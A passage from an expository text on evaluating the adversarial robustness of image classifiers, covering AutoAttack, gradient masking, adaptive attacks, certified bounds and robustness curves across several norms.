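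Fort replies that Zhang's group attacked a demonstration model. Fort also reports that a stronger version using all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test with a correctly limited adaptive attack. That accuracy is less than half the 48.16% first reported for the defense.

He also argues that some successful attacks aren't errors, because they change what people see. When he showed two attacked pictures at a lecture and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from, most agreed with the model that a house was now a road and a patch of sea was now a mountain. Two pictures and a short list are too little evidence to tell how often this happens, but Bartoldson's group had found many such pictures among the successful attacks on their own network, so the effect is real for some networks at this budget.

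### Four attacks that can fail together

AutoAttack, which gave this defense a score of 61.8%, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between raw scores, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by 20. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square, changes patches of the picture at random, without using gradients, and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The version for randomized defenses has only the two PGD attacks, with 20 random draws per step.

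Repeating a robustness test with several attacks has the same weakness as taking a vote among classifiers, because attacks that all follow the gradient may fail on the same pictures.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found an extreme case in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network, which adds a slight correction to the image, in front of an already trained classifier. They trained only the denoising network, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a very small learning rate. The combined system resisted gradient attacks almost completely, even though every part of it is differentiable and its clean accuracy hardly changed.

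They also built randomized ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random each time. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| System | PGD | Square | PGD that skips the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
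| Random choice of three, each with front end | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square, while the random choice of network does the reverse. The random choice probably stops Square because Square compares the loss before and after each change to the picture, and switching networks alters the loss more than the change does. Together the two measures defeat both kinds of attack, but neither removes the errors. The last system kept 70% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomized version with Square added. The attack that lowered its accuracy to 3% left out the front end's gradient, which relied on knowing that the front end barely changes the picture.

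Another experiment shows that different gradient attacks can miss nearly the same errors. Boytsov's group added a front end to a network adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, then attacked the whole system at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 95.2%. The first of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks lowered this to 92.6%, the second lowered it to 92.4%, and the third found nothing more. Square then lowered it to 41.0%. Perturbations made for the network without its front end lowered the whole system's accuracy to 15.2%. So after the first attack, at least 77 in every 100 pictures still had an error that an attacker could find, but the next two attacks together found errors on only 0.2 in 100. For a random choice among three such systems, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the transferred perturbations.

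The masking in the front end made the difference here, not the randomness alone. When the group built random ensembles from three different, adversarially trained architectures without front ends, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average under PGD. Another sign of masking was that systems with front ends kept their accuracy above zero even when the attack could change every pixel value by its full range.

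RobustBench excludes randomized defenses, but researchers still run AutoAttack on them. Boytsov and colleagues did so at first, unaware of the problem, and note that AutoAttack's warning is easy to miss.

### Attacks built for one defense

The attack that skips the front end would not suit a defense that changes the picture heavily. Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about attacks in general in 2020, after re-evaluating thirteen defenses from leading conferences, including the three ensembles described earlier. They got past all thirteen and greatly reduced the reported accuracies, but no single strategy would have worked against every defense. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

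The result from Tramèr's group was more troubling than the 2018 result because testing had improved since then. The share of new defenses that came with an adaptive attack grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own defense. Tramèr's group needed no new techniques, and its attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

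To break a defense, the researchers attacked all of it, including any cleaning step, unless a part was hard to optimize. They looked for the one or two components that a complicated defense depended on. When a loss was hard to raise, they replaced it, for instance with one that made the altered picture match a real picture of another class at an inner layer.

A robustness test can also miss errors because its attack maximizes the wrong loss. A loss is inconsistent if a higher value doesn't always mean a better attack, and then even a perfect search can end at an image that the defense labels correctly. The averaged loss that Dbouk and Shanbhag criticized has this flaw.

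The same weakness affects adversarial training combined with another defense. If the added component blocks the attack that generates the training images, the network trains on perturbations that are too easy. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

They do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defenses are worthless, only that the tests had not shown their value. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

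### Searching without a gradient

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture alters which values are largest, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use. An evaluator can test for such masking by searching part of the input space without using gradients.

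Lucas and colleagues did this by restricting the search to between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of 3,072 pixel values. They laid an evenly spaced grid over these directions. With 1,001 points along one direction, or nine along each of six (about 531,000 in all), a computer can classify every point. They kept the points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the picture, then ran PGD in the same directions and compared the results.

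| Search method | Ordinary network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

A picture counts as vulnerable here if at least one method found an error for it. On the ordinary network, PGD with ten starts found errors for nearly all the vulnerable pictures. On the defended network, it missed errors that the grid found, and it fell further behind as the number of directions grew. In six directions, the grid found an error for every vulnerable picture, while PGD with 20 starts found one for 83%. Extra starts help because each run begins at a different point on a jagged loss surface.

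The method needs a classifier that gives the same answer every time, so the group recommends also testing a fixed version of any randomized defense. The method also gives little information about robustness. If the directions are random and the boundary is flat, an error found within six of 3,072 directions is about √(3,072/6) ≈ 23 times as far away as the nearest error in the full space. The grid therefore finds errors mainly for pictures that have much closer errors in directions it doesn't search.

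### What a passed test establishes

An attack that succeeds proves that an error exists, while an attack that fails proves only that this attack failed. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry: one successful method is enough to break a defense, but a defender has to show that no method can succeed. A certificate does this for individual pictures. For a fixed set of test pictures and a stated budget, the true figure lies between the two kinds of measurement:

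$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under an attack}.$$

For the smoothed ImageNet classifier from Cohen's group, the true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 lies between the certified 49% and the 67% accuracy on unaltered images. An attack can lower the upper bound, and a better certificate can raise the lower bound. For most adversarially trained networks, nobody has a useful lower bound.

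The right-hand inequality holds only if the attack stays within the budget. The first attacks on the 2024 ensemble exceeded it, so their results were not valid upper bounds. Checking whether an attack stays within the budget takes one subtraction per picture. The test pictures are also only a sample, so the bounds have a margin of error when applied to all pictures of the same kind.

Testing with random noise guarantees less than people often expect. Suppose an operator tests a classifier on a million noisy copies of one picture and it labels them all correctly. If the true error rate in that noise were μ, the chance of this result would be (1 − μ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when μ exceeds about 3 in a million. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that μ is no higher than that.

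With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, the formula for the nearest error gives

$$d = 0.1 \times \Phi^{-1}(1 - 0.000003) \approx 0.45.$$

Even if a classifier labels a million noisy copies of an image correctly, there can still be an error at distance 0.45 from the original. The noise has a typical length of 5.5, about twelve times that distance. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes up to 1.74 long, and ruling out an error at that distance with the same noise would take about 10⁶⁸ copies.

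Testing with random noise is even less informative if the boundary isn't flat. Nearly all the noisy copies lie about 5.5 from the original, and the chance that one lands within a distance of 1 is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. A pocket of errors entirely within that distance would not show up in any feasible number of random tests, but an attacker with a useful gradient could still find it. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because its guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the network itself.

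### One norm and one budget

Even an exact robust accuracy would describe only one kind of change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, replace the single figure with a curve. For each picture x, let δ*(x) be the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of pictures for which this perturbation is longer than ε:

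$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[\,\|\delta^*(x)\| > \varepsilon\,\right].$$

An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, instead of any such change within a fixed limit, estimates robust accuracy for every perturbation size at once. The changes it finds can't be smaller than the true minimum, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at each size.

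They tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks under four norms. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0, the number of values changed. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 pictures.

| Training | ℓ1 budget 12 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Against ℓ2 changes | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
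| Against ℓ1 changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Against all three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Against ℓ0 changes | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The networks differ in size and training data as well as in the norm, so the columns don't isolate the norm's effect. But the network in the first row, which ranked best under ℓ∞, fails on more than nine pictures in ten when the attacker may change fewer values by larger amounts. The last network ranked first of all 20 under ℓ0 but has no measurable protection at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

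The ranking also depends on the budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained against all three norms has 11 points less robust accuracy than one trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but it overtakes that network at larger budgets. When Scionis and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack ranking at ten budgets per norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places under ℓ∞. Some of these budgets were far from the usual ones, so the changes don't mean that the standard ranking is wrong at the standard budget.

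Their attacks also serve as a check on AutoAttack at its own budgets. They combined several minimum-size attacks and allowed up to 12,000 computations of the network or its gradient per picture. Under ℓ2, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Under ℓ∞, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 networks, and most differences were a few tenths of a percentage point.

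Two different sets of attacks give nearly the same results for ordinary adversarially trained networks under ℓ∞. This is encouraging for the leading RobustBench scores, but both sets rely mostly on gradients, and the gradient attacks in Boytsov's tests also gave similar results to one another. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method doesn't faithfully test defenses that mask gradients.

They also suggest a shortcut for comparing two defenses. If a test that takes little compute already puts a new defense below an established one at every budget, the operator can reject the new one, because further attacks can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the established defense's curve is accurate. But both curves are only upper bounds on true robustness, and if the established defense's curve is too high because the network masks its gradients, the rejected defense could still be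 the better one.

### Checking every case

In principle, a computer could determine whether a picture has an adversarial example by solving the attacker's problem exactly, which means finding the worst perturbation. Boytsov and colleagues describe this problem as generally intractable, and a common type of network shows why. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The worst perturbation would be easy to find if we knew in advance which units would pass on their input, because the network would then be a linear function.

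Within the perturbation budget, some units always pass their input on, some never do, and others do so only for some perturbations. Each of these undecided units doubles the number of cases. Ten of them create up to 1,024 linear problems to solve, and 100 create up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Efficient verifiers rule out most cases without solving them, but large image networks have millions of units, and a larger budget leaves more of them undecided.

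A faster method computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If the final ranges rule out every wrong class, the picture has a certificate. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the ranges include combinations of values that no actual picture can produce. The ranges widen with every layer, and for a large network without special training they are usually too wide at 8/255 for a conclusive result.
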